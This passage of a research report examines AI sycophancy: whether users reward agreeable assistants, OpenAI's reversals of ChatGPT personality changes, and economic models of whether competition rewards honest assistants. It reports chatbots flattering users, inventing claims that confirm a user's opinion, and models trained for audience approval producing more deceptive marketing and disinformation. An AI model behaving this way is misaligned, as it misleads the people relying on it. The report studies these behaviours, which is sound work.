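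Votes between anonymous answers show a weaker preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three collections of human judgements. One came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. The two answers were equally agreeable in 52% of its comparisons. Where they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. In Community Alignment, which has judgements from annotators in five countries, they did so only slightly more than half the time.

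Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right, as an honest system would. The most relevant exception is moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. For these claims, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was more agreeable than the rejected one 23 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In Community Alignment, the difference was −2 points. Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to their own questions, whereas Community Alignment's annotators took part in a study of people's differing values. People may be more willing to see a false claim corrected when they are not seeking advice for themselves, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

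### Separating a taste for agreement from a taste for correct answers

None of these results distinguishes a preference for agreement from a preference for correct answers. A person who gives an answer usually thinks it is right, so when an assistant agrees, its answer also looks right to him. The man with the cold might give five stars to an assistant that supports his plan because he wants correct advice and believes he got it. If so, he would welcome an honest assistant as soon as he found out which answers were correct, but he would not if he enjoys agreement for its own sake.

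Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment that could tell these two motives apart. Each of 800 American adults answers 30 multiple-choice questions, sees an AI's answer to each and rates it from zero to five stars. Half the participants get questions on English usage and mathematics, and half get questions about politics and society that people often get wrong. The key comparison is between participants who learn the correct answer before they rate the AI's answer and those who learn it only afterward.

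Suppose a participant and an AI both pick B, but the correct answer is C. A participant who doesn't yet know this may rate the AI highly because B looks correct to her. A participant who has just learned the answer knows the AI is wrong, so if she still gives it more stars than she gives an AI that was wrong in some other way, she must value something about the agreement besides its apparent accuracy. The ratings made before the answer is revealed resemble those that developers collect for training, since raters often can't check what they are judging. Comparing them with the ratings made afterward would show how much of the reward for sycophancy comes from factual mistakes and how much from people's tastes.

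The design also varies agreement almost independently of accuracy. When a participant is wrong, the AI agrees with her 45% of the time in one condition and 25% in the other, but gives the correct answer at nearly the same rate in both (44% and 47%). Participants have a reason to rate sincerely because the researchers tie the ratings to the kind of answers an AI assistant would give them. Participants also state how much they would pay for an AI that fits their ratings. At the end, they predict their score on ten further questions, which would show whether frequent agreement makes people overestimate themselves.

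Even with this design, a participant might forgive an AI for a mistake she also made, because it seems an easy one to make, and that would look like a taste for agreement. The three economists registered the study in May 2026 and do not appear to have published any results. Their registration mentions a pilot in which the smallest effect was 0.62 standard deviations but gives no breakdown.

### What happened when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's personality

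Developers see much more user behaviour than any experiment can produce. OpenAI has twice had to reverse a change in ChatGPT's personality, once because the new version was too agreeable and once partly because users found it too cold.

The first reversal concerned the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which had done well in small trials with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers and how people use the product. Two days after finishing the release, the company had decided the model was behaving badly. The update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

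In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for relying too much on short-term feedback and not considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That is plausible, but the episode is poor evidence that users would have turned against the update, because OpenAI withdrew it within days and published no figures showing that people had used ChatGPT less. The episode does show that a company can measure approval in several ways, find it in all of them and still release an update that it regrets almost at once.

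The second reversal came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users complained that the new model was colder and harsher, and Fortune (2025) reports a comparison to an "overworked secretary". Within a day or so, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, could keep using GPT-4o. In a post reproduced by the NE Herald, he admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

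Few people ended up using the older model, though this episode looks like strong demand for an agreeable assistant. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT and said that 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company said it had earlier brought the model back because some paying users preferred its warmth and wanted more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model. Some users protested again before the retirement in February, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

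However, the 0.1% figure probably understates the demand for warmth. Altman's offer covered only paying subscribers, so most users could not have chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI had also used users' feedback to shape the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave people less reason to go back. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational in January 2026, then made the model's responses "more measured and grounded in tone" less than three weeks later.

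Altman told Platformer that only a very small percentage of users had formed something like a personal relationship with a model. But in remarks quoted by Futurism, he said hundreds of millions of others had got used to ChatGPT validating certain things and being supportive. The people who protest are few, and a company can satisfy them with an optional model. The larger group matters more for a minority of honest AI systems, because its members mostly accept whatever the default model gives them.

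Figures from Altman, quoted by Willison (2025), show how strongly defaults affect which models people use. Before GPT-5, people generally had to select a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, from a menu. On a given day, 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used one. GPT-5 chose automatically when to use longer reasoning, and the shares soon rose to 24% and 7%. Limits on free accounts explain some of the earlier low use among free users, but Plus subscribers were paying for access to better models and mostly didn't select them. An honest assistant that people have to seek out would face the same inertia, even among people who would like it once they tried it.

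### People who notice sycophancy and look elsewhere

Some users do object to sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the large Reddit community r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. They estimate that 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 10.0% expressed positive ones. People dealing with trauma, depression or isolation were among those who valued it, and some credited ChatGPT's support with helping them through a crisis.

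The critics exposed ChatGPT's sycophancy in several ways. Some proposed a business idea that they knew was bad, and ChatGPT praised it. Others asked the same question with a different slant, or pretended to be someone else. Some gave the same request to Claude or Gemini, which criticised work that ChatGPT had praised.

Their responses affect the honest share in different ways. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions that tell ChatGPT to challenge the user or drop the compliments, and one person had learned to phrase questions without hinting at the answer he hoped for. If these methods work, they raise *h* without users changing assistants. Other people switched to a competitor or stopped asking AI about personal matters, and some just ignored the compliments. Ignoring them does nothing about a one-sided choice of facts, which Conlon and Schwardmann found predicted people's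 decisions better than flattery did.

These percentages don't measure how common such users are. Noshin and colleagues estimated feelings from lists of emotional words, and they found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the sample is full of people who had already noticed it. Most participants in the programming experiment by Bo and colleagues didn't notice it, and a person who doesn't notice has no reason to adjust the settings or try a competitor.

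Noshin and colleagues also provide most of the limited evidence on people who use more than one assistant. They show that some users deliberately compare assistants, and one Reddit user in their study advises checking at least three independent sources. But they don't estimate how many people do this, and none of the experiments above measured it either. The user totals that companies publish don't show how many people are counted in more than one of them. The number matters because the share of honest answers a person gets from a single assistant depends entirely on that assistant, while someone who uses several can at least notice when they disagree.

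### Reconciling ratings, choices and incentives

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because they compare different levels of agreement. Cheng and colleagues and Naveed and Fain found that people give higher ratings to ordinary agreement than to criticism or strict accuracy. Naveed and Fain saw no further gain from stronger agreement, and in the experiment where people's requests could take effect, Conlon and Schwardmann found slightly lower demand for the more sycophantic chatbot. A simple explanation is that approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of today's assistants and then levels off. Developers who train on approval would then probably end up near that level.

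The subject also matters. Agreement was most attractive when people brought their own conflicts and dilemmas, and least attractive in Conlon and Schwardmann's decision tasks, most of which were for real money. Incentives may explain this difference, since people lose nothing by saying they would return to an assistant, but no experiment has varied the incentives while keeping the subject the same. Participants who chose among three assistants did not go on to use the one they picked, and Conlon and Schwardmann carried out very few of their participants' requests, so neither result shows what someone paying for a subscription would choose.

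No experiment has yet offered people an assistant that agrees when they are right and disagrees when they are wrong. Such an assistant might lose less approval than the critical ones did. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, endorsement raised people's intention to return by 13%. If an honest assistant disagreed in three conversations out of ten and missed that gain only in those three, its average rating would be only 3% to 4% lower than that of an assistant that always agreed. This assumes that people average over their conversations. Someone who mainly remembers being told he was wrong might leave anyway. He might also have a rational reason to doubt a source that contradicts his beliefs, a possibility the next section examines.

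A small average loss could also conceal a much larger loss among the users who most need honest answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for agreeable answers in conversations where users showed little openness to disagreement. If these users avoid honest assistants, those assistants will mostly serve people who were already willing to hear that they were wrong. The honest share could then seem adequate across the whole market but be close to zero among people like the man with the antibiotics.

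## Whether competition between providers rewards honesty

An honest assistant with few users could still improve everyone's answers if its rivals had to match its honesty to keep their users. But competition could instead reward whichever provider agrees with users most readily. Economists worked out versions of both arguments for newspapers long before anyone applied them to AI. The conclusions differ mainly because of different assumptions about what users can find out.

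### How misaligned providers can end up informing the user

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for a small honest share. It models one user and several AI providers. The user must choose an action *a*, such as a treatment, without knowing the state of the world *y*, such as the patient's illness. Her utility, *u*(*a*, *y*), runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on how well the action suits the state. Each provider *i* has its own utility, *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*). The providers know something about the state that she doesn't, and each wants to influence her choice.

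Each provider first commits to a conversation rule that determines how its assistant replies to anything the user might say. Releasing a trained model is roughly such a commitment, because retraining it is slow and expensive. The user knows all the rules, talks to each assistant separately, updates her beliefs correctly and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The providers foresee how she will respond when they choose their rules. Collina and colleagues ask how well she does in a Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own rule.

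No provider has to share her goals. The model relies instead on the convex hull condition, which requires some weighted average of the providers' goals to come close to hers. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the largest error in the match.

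The paper's example is a doctor who consults medical assistants from competing drug companies. Each assistant favours better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are three companies with one drug each, and each assistant's utility from a prescription is the benefit to the patient, plus 0.3 if the drug is its sponsor's. Each assistant favours a different drug, so the biases cancel out and the average of the three utilities is the benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor picks. Adding a constant of −0.1 makes the average equal to the benefit, so *ε* is zero.

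The proof uses the fact that, in equilibrium, no provider would gain by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned assistant would use. Whichever provider switched, the user would learn the best action and take it. Every provider must therefore like the equilibrium outcome at least as much as the fully informed one, and so must any weighted average of their utilities. One such average is within *ε* of the user's own utility, so she does at most 2*ε* worse than she would with a perfectly aligned assistant, even if nobody knows the weights.

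This version assumes an aligned assistant could teach the user exactly which action is best. Collina and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for cases where it could only teach her roughly how good each action is. In these cases, the user reports her beliefs frankly and picks better actions more often, but doesn't always pick the best one. The guarantee is slightly weaker, to allow for imprecise conversation and imperfect choices. It also requires her information and the assistants' to overlap, so that neither is useful only in combination with the other.

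In their third result, a user evaluates every assistant and then uses only the one that leads to the best decisions on average. The 2*ε* guarantee then holds without any assumption about what each party knows. An employer that tests several assistants and signs a contract for one comes fairly close to this.

### What one honest provider would change

Collina and colleagues don't discuss honest minorities, but a single honest provider is enough to meet their condition. If one provider wants only what is best for the user, it can take a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0, which makes *ε* zero whatever its market share. When the user picks a single assistant, she can always choose the honest one, so a rival can keep her only by helping her decide equally well. The honest provider could have almost no users while everyone got good advice.

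However, the honest provider would have to be as well informed as its rivals. In this model, all providers have the same information. A small honest company with a weaker AI system could guarantee its users only the decisions that its own knowledge supports.

Without an honest provider, the result depends on whether the providers' biases cancel out, and sycophantic biases don't. Suppose the three medical assistants each add 0.3 to whatever treatment the user already had in mind, instead of to their sponsor's drug. Every weighted average then adds 0.3 to that treatment and nothing to the others. Correcting by the best constant, −0.15, still leaves an error of 0.15, so the guarantee allows the user to lose up to 0.3, the full size of the bias. If one assistant added only 0.02, giving it all the weight would reduce the possible loss to 0.02. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on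 the least sycophantic provider, so even a nearly honest minority can improve it.

Even the drug companies' biases cancel out only if the doctor is certain to prescribe something. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the average of the three assistants adds 0.1 to every drug and nothing to prescribing nothing, so the guarantee allows a loss of 0.1. The man with the cold needs no drug, which is the only option that none of the three companies has a commercial reason to argue for.

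Biases could also cancel out if every developer aimed at the user's goals and missed in its own random way. Collina and colleagues calculate that, with two possible actions and two states, 254 such providers would bring *ε* down to 0.1 with 95% probability. This is a cautious upper limit, and their experiments suggest that fewer may be enough. They had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios and a set of films using 100 differently worded versions of a prompt. The best weighted average of the 100 versions' ratings had about 52% less squared error than the best single version on the moral scenarios, and about 71% less on the films. The weights matter, because a plain average did worse than the best single version on the films.

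These tests gave the models no information about what the user already believed, so the tests could not detect a bias that depends on the user's beliefs. Such a bias seems common to the whole market. All 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned towards whichever side the user favoured.

### Where the model departs from the market for assistants

The guarantee depends on providers reacting to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with a probability of two thirds, and the judge wants the correct verdict. Both lawyers know the truth, and their goals add up exactly to hers. If each lawyer acts as though he were her only adviser, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because she would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent client innocent, and also half the guilty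 ones. When the judge hears "innocent", guilt and innocence are equally likely, and she acquits. Her verdict is correct two thirds of the time, no more often than if she had convicted everyone. If each lawyer had taken the other's strategy into account, she would always be right.

AI providers watch their competitors, but they may not expect users to check one assistant's answer against another's. If most people use only one assistant, each company can offer one-sided answers with little risk that a competitor's assistant will contradict them.

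In the model, providers also care only about what the user does, and gain nothing from being chosen. This assumption fits a drug company's assistant better than a subscription business, which mostly wants customers to come back. A provider that wants to be chosen has good reason to be honest if users choose by how well it helps them decide, but has reason to agree with them if they choose by how a conversation feels. In the previous section's experiments, people rated endorsing replies more highly, and Cheng and colleagues warn that this preference shapes developers' incentives.

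Most of the theory's promise depends on the user being able to evaluate every system. Collina and colleagues explicitly assume that she uses the assistants optimally and draws the right conclusions from what she hears. Real users tend to mistake a validating chatbot for an unbiased one, which *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls a "bias blind spot". A user with this blind spot would rank the honest assistant below the sycophantic one and believe she had compared them fairly.

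*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) has a simple formula for what happens next. Without sycophancy, the probability that someone uses an AI falls as the gap grows between the person's values and the AI's model of them. Sycophancy hides a fraction *s* of that gap:

probability of use = exp(−*γ*(1 − *s*) × gap²)

Here, *γ* is how strongly people react to a gap they can see. If *γ* times the squared gap is 2, the probability of use is 14% when nothing is hidden and 67% when sycophancy hides 80% of the gap. The formula is assumed rather than measured, but it shows how sycophancy can keep users by hiding some of the gap that would otherwise drive them away.

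Finally, the user's utility in Collina and colleagues' model depends only on her action and the state of the world, so she gains nothing from being agreed with. Someone who enjoys hearing that he is right may knowingly accept slightly worse decisions in return. Competition would then reward providers for agreeing with him rather than for being honest.

### Personalised assistants and competing platforms

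Two papers from 2026 relax some of these assumptions. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users with different goals. It compares personalised assistants, which can follow a different conversation rule for each user, with anonymous ones, which use the same rule for everyone.

The guarantee for personalised assistants requires a version of the convex hull condition that holds user by user. Each provider's utility must split into a separate part for each user, and some combination of the providers' parts for a given user must match that user's goals. Every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned assistant that knows what all the providers know. Under the same condition, anonymous assistants can tell users almost nothing of value, because a provider that dislikes what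 some users would do with a piece of information may withhold it from everyone. New users can also disrupt a good equilibrium among anonymous assistants, but the original users keep their guarantee when assistants are personalised.

This result holds because providers compete for each user separately and each user picks the assistant that leads her to the best decisions. If she instead picks the one she finds most agreeable, a provider that knows her opinions can match them more closely. So personalisation probably strengthens the existing incentive, whether that is to help users decide well or to agree with them.

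*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that users know what each provider offers. In its model, a software agent chooses among competing platforms for the user, and each platform recommends an item and describes how relevant it is. A platform can exaggerate without any direct penalty. The agent learns the item's true value only after the user consumes it.

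If the agent keeps no record of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the highest possible relevance. The descriptions then carry no information, and the agent chooses at random. A platform that described a mediocre item accurately would be chosen less often than its rivals. By analogy, a calibrated assistant that reports 80% confidence would look worse than competitors that always sound certain, at least until someone checked their answers.

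Keeping a record of each platform's accuracy helps, but it takes time. After each purchase, the agent compares the description with the item and discounts that platform's later claims. The agent learns about only one platform from each purchase, so the number of purchases needed grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Suppose ten platforms each exaggerate by a constant amount, and accurate comparison would improve the average choice by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent relies on each platform's latest result, 50 purchases are enough to guarantee that the user does no worse than if she had stayed with her original platform.

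Before that point, the user can do much worse. Zheng and colleagues describe a market in which one platform is perfect, the user's original platform is fairly good and the rest are worthless, but all of them claim to be perfect. If there are 20 platforms and the original one is worth 0.5, her average over the first ten purchases is at most 0.15. The problem continues even after she finds the perfect platform, because the untested ones still look just as good. In a simulation based on Amazon data, keeping records corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform.

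A single honest assistant among many sycophantic ones is in this situation. Each additional sycophantic assistant makes the honest one harder to find, even if the honest one's answers stay the same. Shoppers in this model learn the exact value of everything they buy, but people who ask for advice often never learn whether it was right.

### What models learn when they compete for approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the opposite mechanism, in which competition for an audience makes models less truthful. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different personalities, who each gave their thoughts and picked the message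 they preferred.

In one form of training, the models learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In another, they also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new material, using GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content.

According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales pair combines figures from different training methods, and the votes pair combines figures from different training methods and different models. The summary's increases in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head comparisons. The table shows each model's wins beside its own rate of falsehood,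 using the training method that included the audience's thoughts.

| Task and model | Comparisons won against the original | Messages with falsehoods, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

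False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to remain truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

But the link between lying and winning is weaker than the summary suggests. Llama won more often on social media while becoming more truthful, and Qwen misrepresented products more often but gained almost nothing in sales. Most messages still contained no detected falsehoods. People also seem to prefer the trained model's pitches. They chose Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), though El and Zou ran this check only for that model's sales pitches.

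The audience saw the competing messages but not the product description, biography or article behind them, and false claims, such as that a watch case was silicone, drew no later complaints. The experiment is therefore a good test of competition only when the truth never comes out. It also tested persuasion aimed at a general audience, whereas a sycophantic assistant fits its answer to one person.

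### What the economics of news predicts

The oldest relevant economic model is also the most encouraging. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a decision maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision, who can withhold facts but can't invent them. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result, all the facts are revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. One party is enough, however many others would prefer silence, because a verifiable fact is equally convincing whoever reports it.

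A factual sycophant obeys the same rule, because everything it says is true. A single honest assistant could therefore supply everything the others left out, if the user consults it and can verify what it says. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a sufficiently sophisticated decision maker may not need competition. She can assume that anything an interested party leaves out is bad news, so the party gains nothing by withholding it. Competition is not generally enough for unsophisticated decision makers, whom users with a bias blind spot seem to resemble more.

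Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers enjoy reading what they already believe. Readers also dislike obvious slant, so a newspaper balances the two. If a reader expects *b* and the data show *d*, the most profitable report is

*n* = (*φb* + *χd*) / (*φ* + *χ*)

where *φ* measures the reader's taste for confirmation and *χ* the dislike of slant. Suppose a reader expects the economy to grow by 4%, but the data show no growth. If the two tastes are equally strong, the newspaper's choice of facts will give the impression of 2% growth. If *φ* is zero, even a monopoly reports the data accurately.

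In a model where all readers share the same belief, adding a second newspaper doesn't change the slant. The two papers compete on price until they make no profit, and both still tell readers what they want to hear. An honest paper would be less enjoyable to read and couldn't charge more than its slanted rival, so it would need a subsidy to survive.

When readers disagree, the two newspapers slant their reports in opposite directions, because similar newspapers have to compete harder on price. If beliefs run evenly from −1 to 1, one newspaper slants towards −1.5 and the other towards 1.5, beyond the beliefs of even their most extreme readers. The average reader becomes worse informed, but someone who reads both can get the whole story, because each newspaper prints the facts that the other leaves out. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences between readers matter more for accuracy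 than competition does.

This remedy works less well for AI assistants. A left-wing reader can buy the right-wing paper because each newspaper slants towards its whole audience, but a sycophantic assistant slants towards whoever is asking. If the man with the cold consults four of them, all four may leave out the same facts, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal what is missing. He is, in effect, in a market where every reader shares his beliefs. He could ask again while pretending to hold the opposite view, as a few Reddit users do. Otherwise, he needs an assistant that doesn't slant its answers. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's account of cross-checking, one such source is enough to fill in what the others omit.

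### How contradicting a user costs a source its reputation

Bias can arise even if nobody enjoys having their beliefs confirmed. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains that it also doesn't require reporters with an agenda or political pressure. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) derives it from how sensible people judge a source whose quality they don't know. Someone who is fairly sure of a claim will reasonably suspect that a source that contradicts it is poor. A source that wants to look accurate then has a reason to agree with that person, although everyone may be worse off as a result.

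Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim. She gives even odds that a new assistant is either perfect or no better than a coin flip. By her reckoning, a perfect assistant would agree with her 80% of the time and a coin-flipper 50% of the time. If the assistant agrees, the probability that it is perfect rises from 50% to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62%

If it disagrees, that probability falls to

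0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 29%

Although she has reasoned correctly and has no preference for flattery, the assistant that disagreed with her will move her log-odds on the next question only about 0.4 times as far as one that agreed. If the one that disagreed was honest and the one that agreed was sycophantic, the trust ratio *r* has dropped from 1 to about 0.4 after a single answer.

If she later learns for certain that the claim was false, her trust in the assistant that contradicted her rises to 67%, because a perfect assistant was bound to be right and a coin-flipper had an even chance. Her trust in the one that agreed falls to zero, since a perfect assistant would not have made that error. In practice, people allow for occasional mistakes, so the fall would be smaller.

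An assistant that knows the claim is false can therefore gain trust by saying so, but only if the user is likely enough to find out. At 80% confidence, honesty earns more trust on average if she learns the truth at least 33% of the time. If the assistant itself is only 80% sure that she is wrong, the figure rises to 45%. It also depends on how confident she was to begin with:

| User's confidence in the false claim | Trust after agreement | Trust after disagreement | How often the truth must come out for honesty to pay |
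|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 44% | 13% |
| 80% | 62% | 29% | 33% |
| 95% | 66% | 9% | 46% |

The more firmly someone believes something false, the less an assistant gains by correcting them. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less media bias where people get independent evidence of the truth. They expect more bias in stories whose outcome stays unknown for a long time, according to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006). Competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias in their model, because one outlet's report can expose another's distortion.

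The calculation changes if the user suspects flattery instead of incompetence. Suppose she thinks the assistant is equally likely to be perfect or a sycophant that always agrees. Agreement lowers the probability that it is perfect from 50% to 44%, and a single disagreement proves that it isn't a sycophant. Honest assistants would gain a lot if users thought this way, but the bias blind spot suggests that few people suspect flattery.

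### When honesty pays

Whether competition helps the honest minority depends first on whether users learn if the advice they got was right. A wrong tax calculation can lead to a penalty, and faulty code can fail to run, so in these areas users could plausibly learn the truth often enough to pass the thresholds above. They rarely learn it when they ask whether to forgive a friend or how to vote. A good outcome can also easily hide bad advice. The man with the cold will probably recover within about a week with or without the antibiotics. If he takes them, he will conclude that the four assistants that supported him were right, and he will trust the fifth even less.

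Whether competition rewards honesty also depends on who chooses the assistant. A hospital or an employer can test assistants on thousands of past cases whose outcomes it knows, which is close to what Collina and colleagues assume and far more than one person can do. It also has less reason to prefer an assistant that flatters its staff. An honest provider could therefore win such contracts even if individuals prefer its rivals. Public tests could also help individuals choose, but only if the tests measure the kind of sycophancy that matters for the decision and people act on the results.

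An honest provider also has to stay in business until users find out that it is honest. Meanwhile, it may lose customers to assistants that sound more confident or supportive. A large company could cover the losses from other revenue, and a public body could run an assistant without needing users' approval. If the honest provider survives, its effect on rivals depends on how many users would leave them for it. In Collina and colleagues' model, all users would switch at once for better decisions, so even a provider with no market share can discipline the rest. If only a few users pay attention to accuracy, a rival can let them go and keep agreeing with everyone else.

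## One person who consults honest and sycophantic systems

If competition leaves most assistants sycophantic, a person's beliefs depend on how she combines their answers with the few honest ones she gets. The most detailed model of this process has only one chatbot, which is sometimes impartial and sometimes sycophantic. With a small change, the model also describes someone who consults several systems and provides a rough estimate of the share of honest answers she needs.

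### How a perfect reasoner becomes convinced of something false

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built the model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to explain why some people become certain of outlandish ideas during long conversations with a chatbot. One accountant with no history of mental illness came to believe, within weeks, that he was trapped in a false universe. They asked whether this could happen to someone who reasons correctly from everything she hears but doesn't know that the chatbot is sycophantic.

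Their user is unsure which of two claims is true. In their example, vaccines are either safe, which is the truth, or dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random according to her beliefs. If she gives a 70% probability that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two new facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact points to the truth with a probability of 3/5.
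3. The chatbot replies. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
4. The user updates her beliefs as if the reply were impartial. A claim that points to danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5.

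Suppose she starts out thinking vaccines are as likely to be dangerous as safe, and happens to voice a doubt about them. A sycophantic reply raises her estimate of the probability that they are dangerous to 60%, which makes her more likely to voice a doubt next time and get another reply that supports it. Once she has heard 12 more claims that vaccines are dangerous than that they are safe, her odds are about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of the false claim that they are dangerous.

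Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every rate of sycophancy from 0% to 100%, in ten-point steps. They counted the conversations in which the user at some point became at least 99% certain of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, and their settings imply a chance of under 1%. The proportion rose with the rate of sycophancy, reaching half when every reply was sycophantic. Even a 10% rate made false certainty significantly more common. The other users in the fully sycophantic conversations became just as certain of the truth, but only because they happened to voice it early.

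A chatbot that made random claims instead of agreeable ones also misled users, but less often at every rate. The extra harm therefore comes from the feedback loop between what the user says and how the chatbot replies. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and found that 44.5% of users ended up certain of the falsehood when 80% of replies were sycophantic, and 50.6% when all were.

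### The honest share a convinced person needs

*Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) points out that earlier models of these spirals have one user, one chatbot and no other outside influence. But the user in Chandra and colleagues' model can't tell which replies are impartial, so it makes no difference to her whether they come from one chatbot that is sometimes sycophantic or from several systems. If each of her questions goes to an honest system with probability *h* and otherwise to a sycophantic one, the rate of sycophancy in the simulations is 1 − *h*. Chandra and colleagues don't calculate how large *h* has to be, so the formulas and thresholds below are this report's own.

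Let *p* be the probability that the user gives to the truth. Her log-odds are the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. Suppose one sycophantic answer moves her log-odds by one unit and one honest answer moves them by *r* units, where *r* is the trust ratio. An honest answer points to the truth with probability *q*, its reliability, and away from it otherwise, so on average it moves her *r*(2*q* − 1) units towards the truth. A sycophantic answer points to the truth only if she has just voiced it, which happens with probability *p*, so its average effect is 2*p* − 1. Her expected step is therefore proportional to

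*hr*(2*q* − 1) + (1 − *h*)(2*p* − 1)

For someone who is nearly certain of the falsehood, *p* is close to zero and almost every sycophantic answer pushes her further from the truth. The expected step then points to the truth only if

*h* > 1 / (1 + *r*(2*q* − 1))

Chandra and colleagues' settings correspond to *q* = 0.6 and *r* = 1. The table shows the honest share needed for these and some other values.

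| Trust ratio *r* | Share needed if honest answers are right 60% of the time | Share needed if they are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 93% | 76% |
| 1 | 83% | 56% |
| 2.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 33% | 11% |

If a user is nearly certain of a falsehood and trusts all answers equally, a minority of honest answers is never enough to correct her. Even if honest answers were always right, they would have to make up more than half of what she hears, because each sycophantic answer cancels one of them. A minority can correct her only if she gives honest answers more weight. The experiments described earlier suggest that people often give more weight to the assistant that agrees with them. The first row uses the ratio from the earlier example of an assistant that contradicted its user once.

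It is hard to say which side of these thresholds today's assistants fall on. Chandra and colleagues cite sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% for leading models on SycEval, which would leave an honest share of roughly 30% to 50% at most. With equal trust, that is below the threshold in both columns. Anthropic's figures for Claude would leave an honest share of roughly 91% for personal guidance overall, 75% for relationships and 62% for spirituality. All three are above the 56% threshold, but only the first is above the 83% threshold. The two sets of figures aren't comparable because SycEval covers disputed facts and Anthropic's study covers personal guidance.

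### When an undecided person drifts towards the truth

Someone with an open mind needs far less help. At even odds, *p* is one half, so sycophantic answers support each side equally often and cancel out on average. Any positive honest share then gives her an expected step towards the truth. But this holds only while she stays close to undecided. The drift reverses once her belief in the truth falls below

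*p* = ½ × [1 − *hr*(2*q* − 1) / (1 − *h*)]

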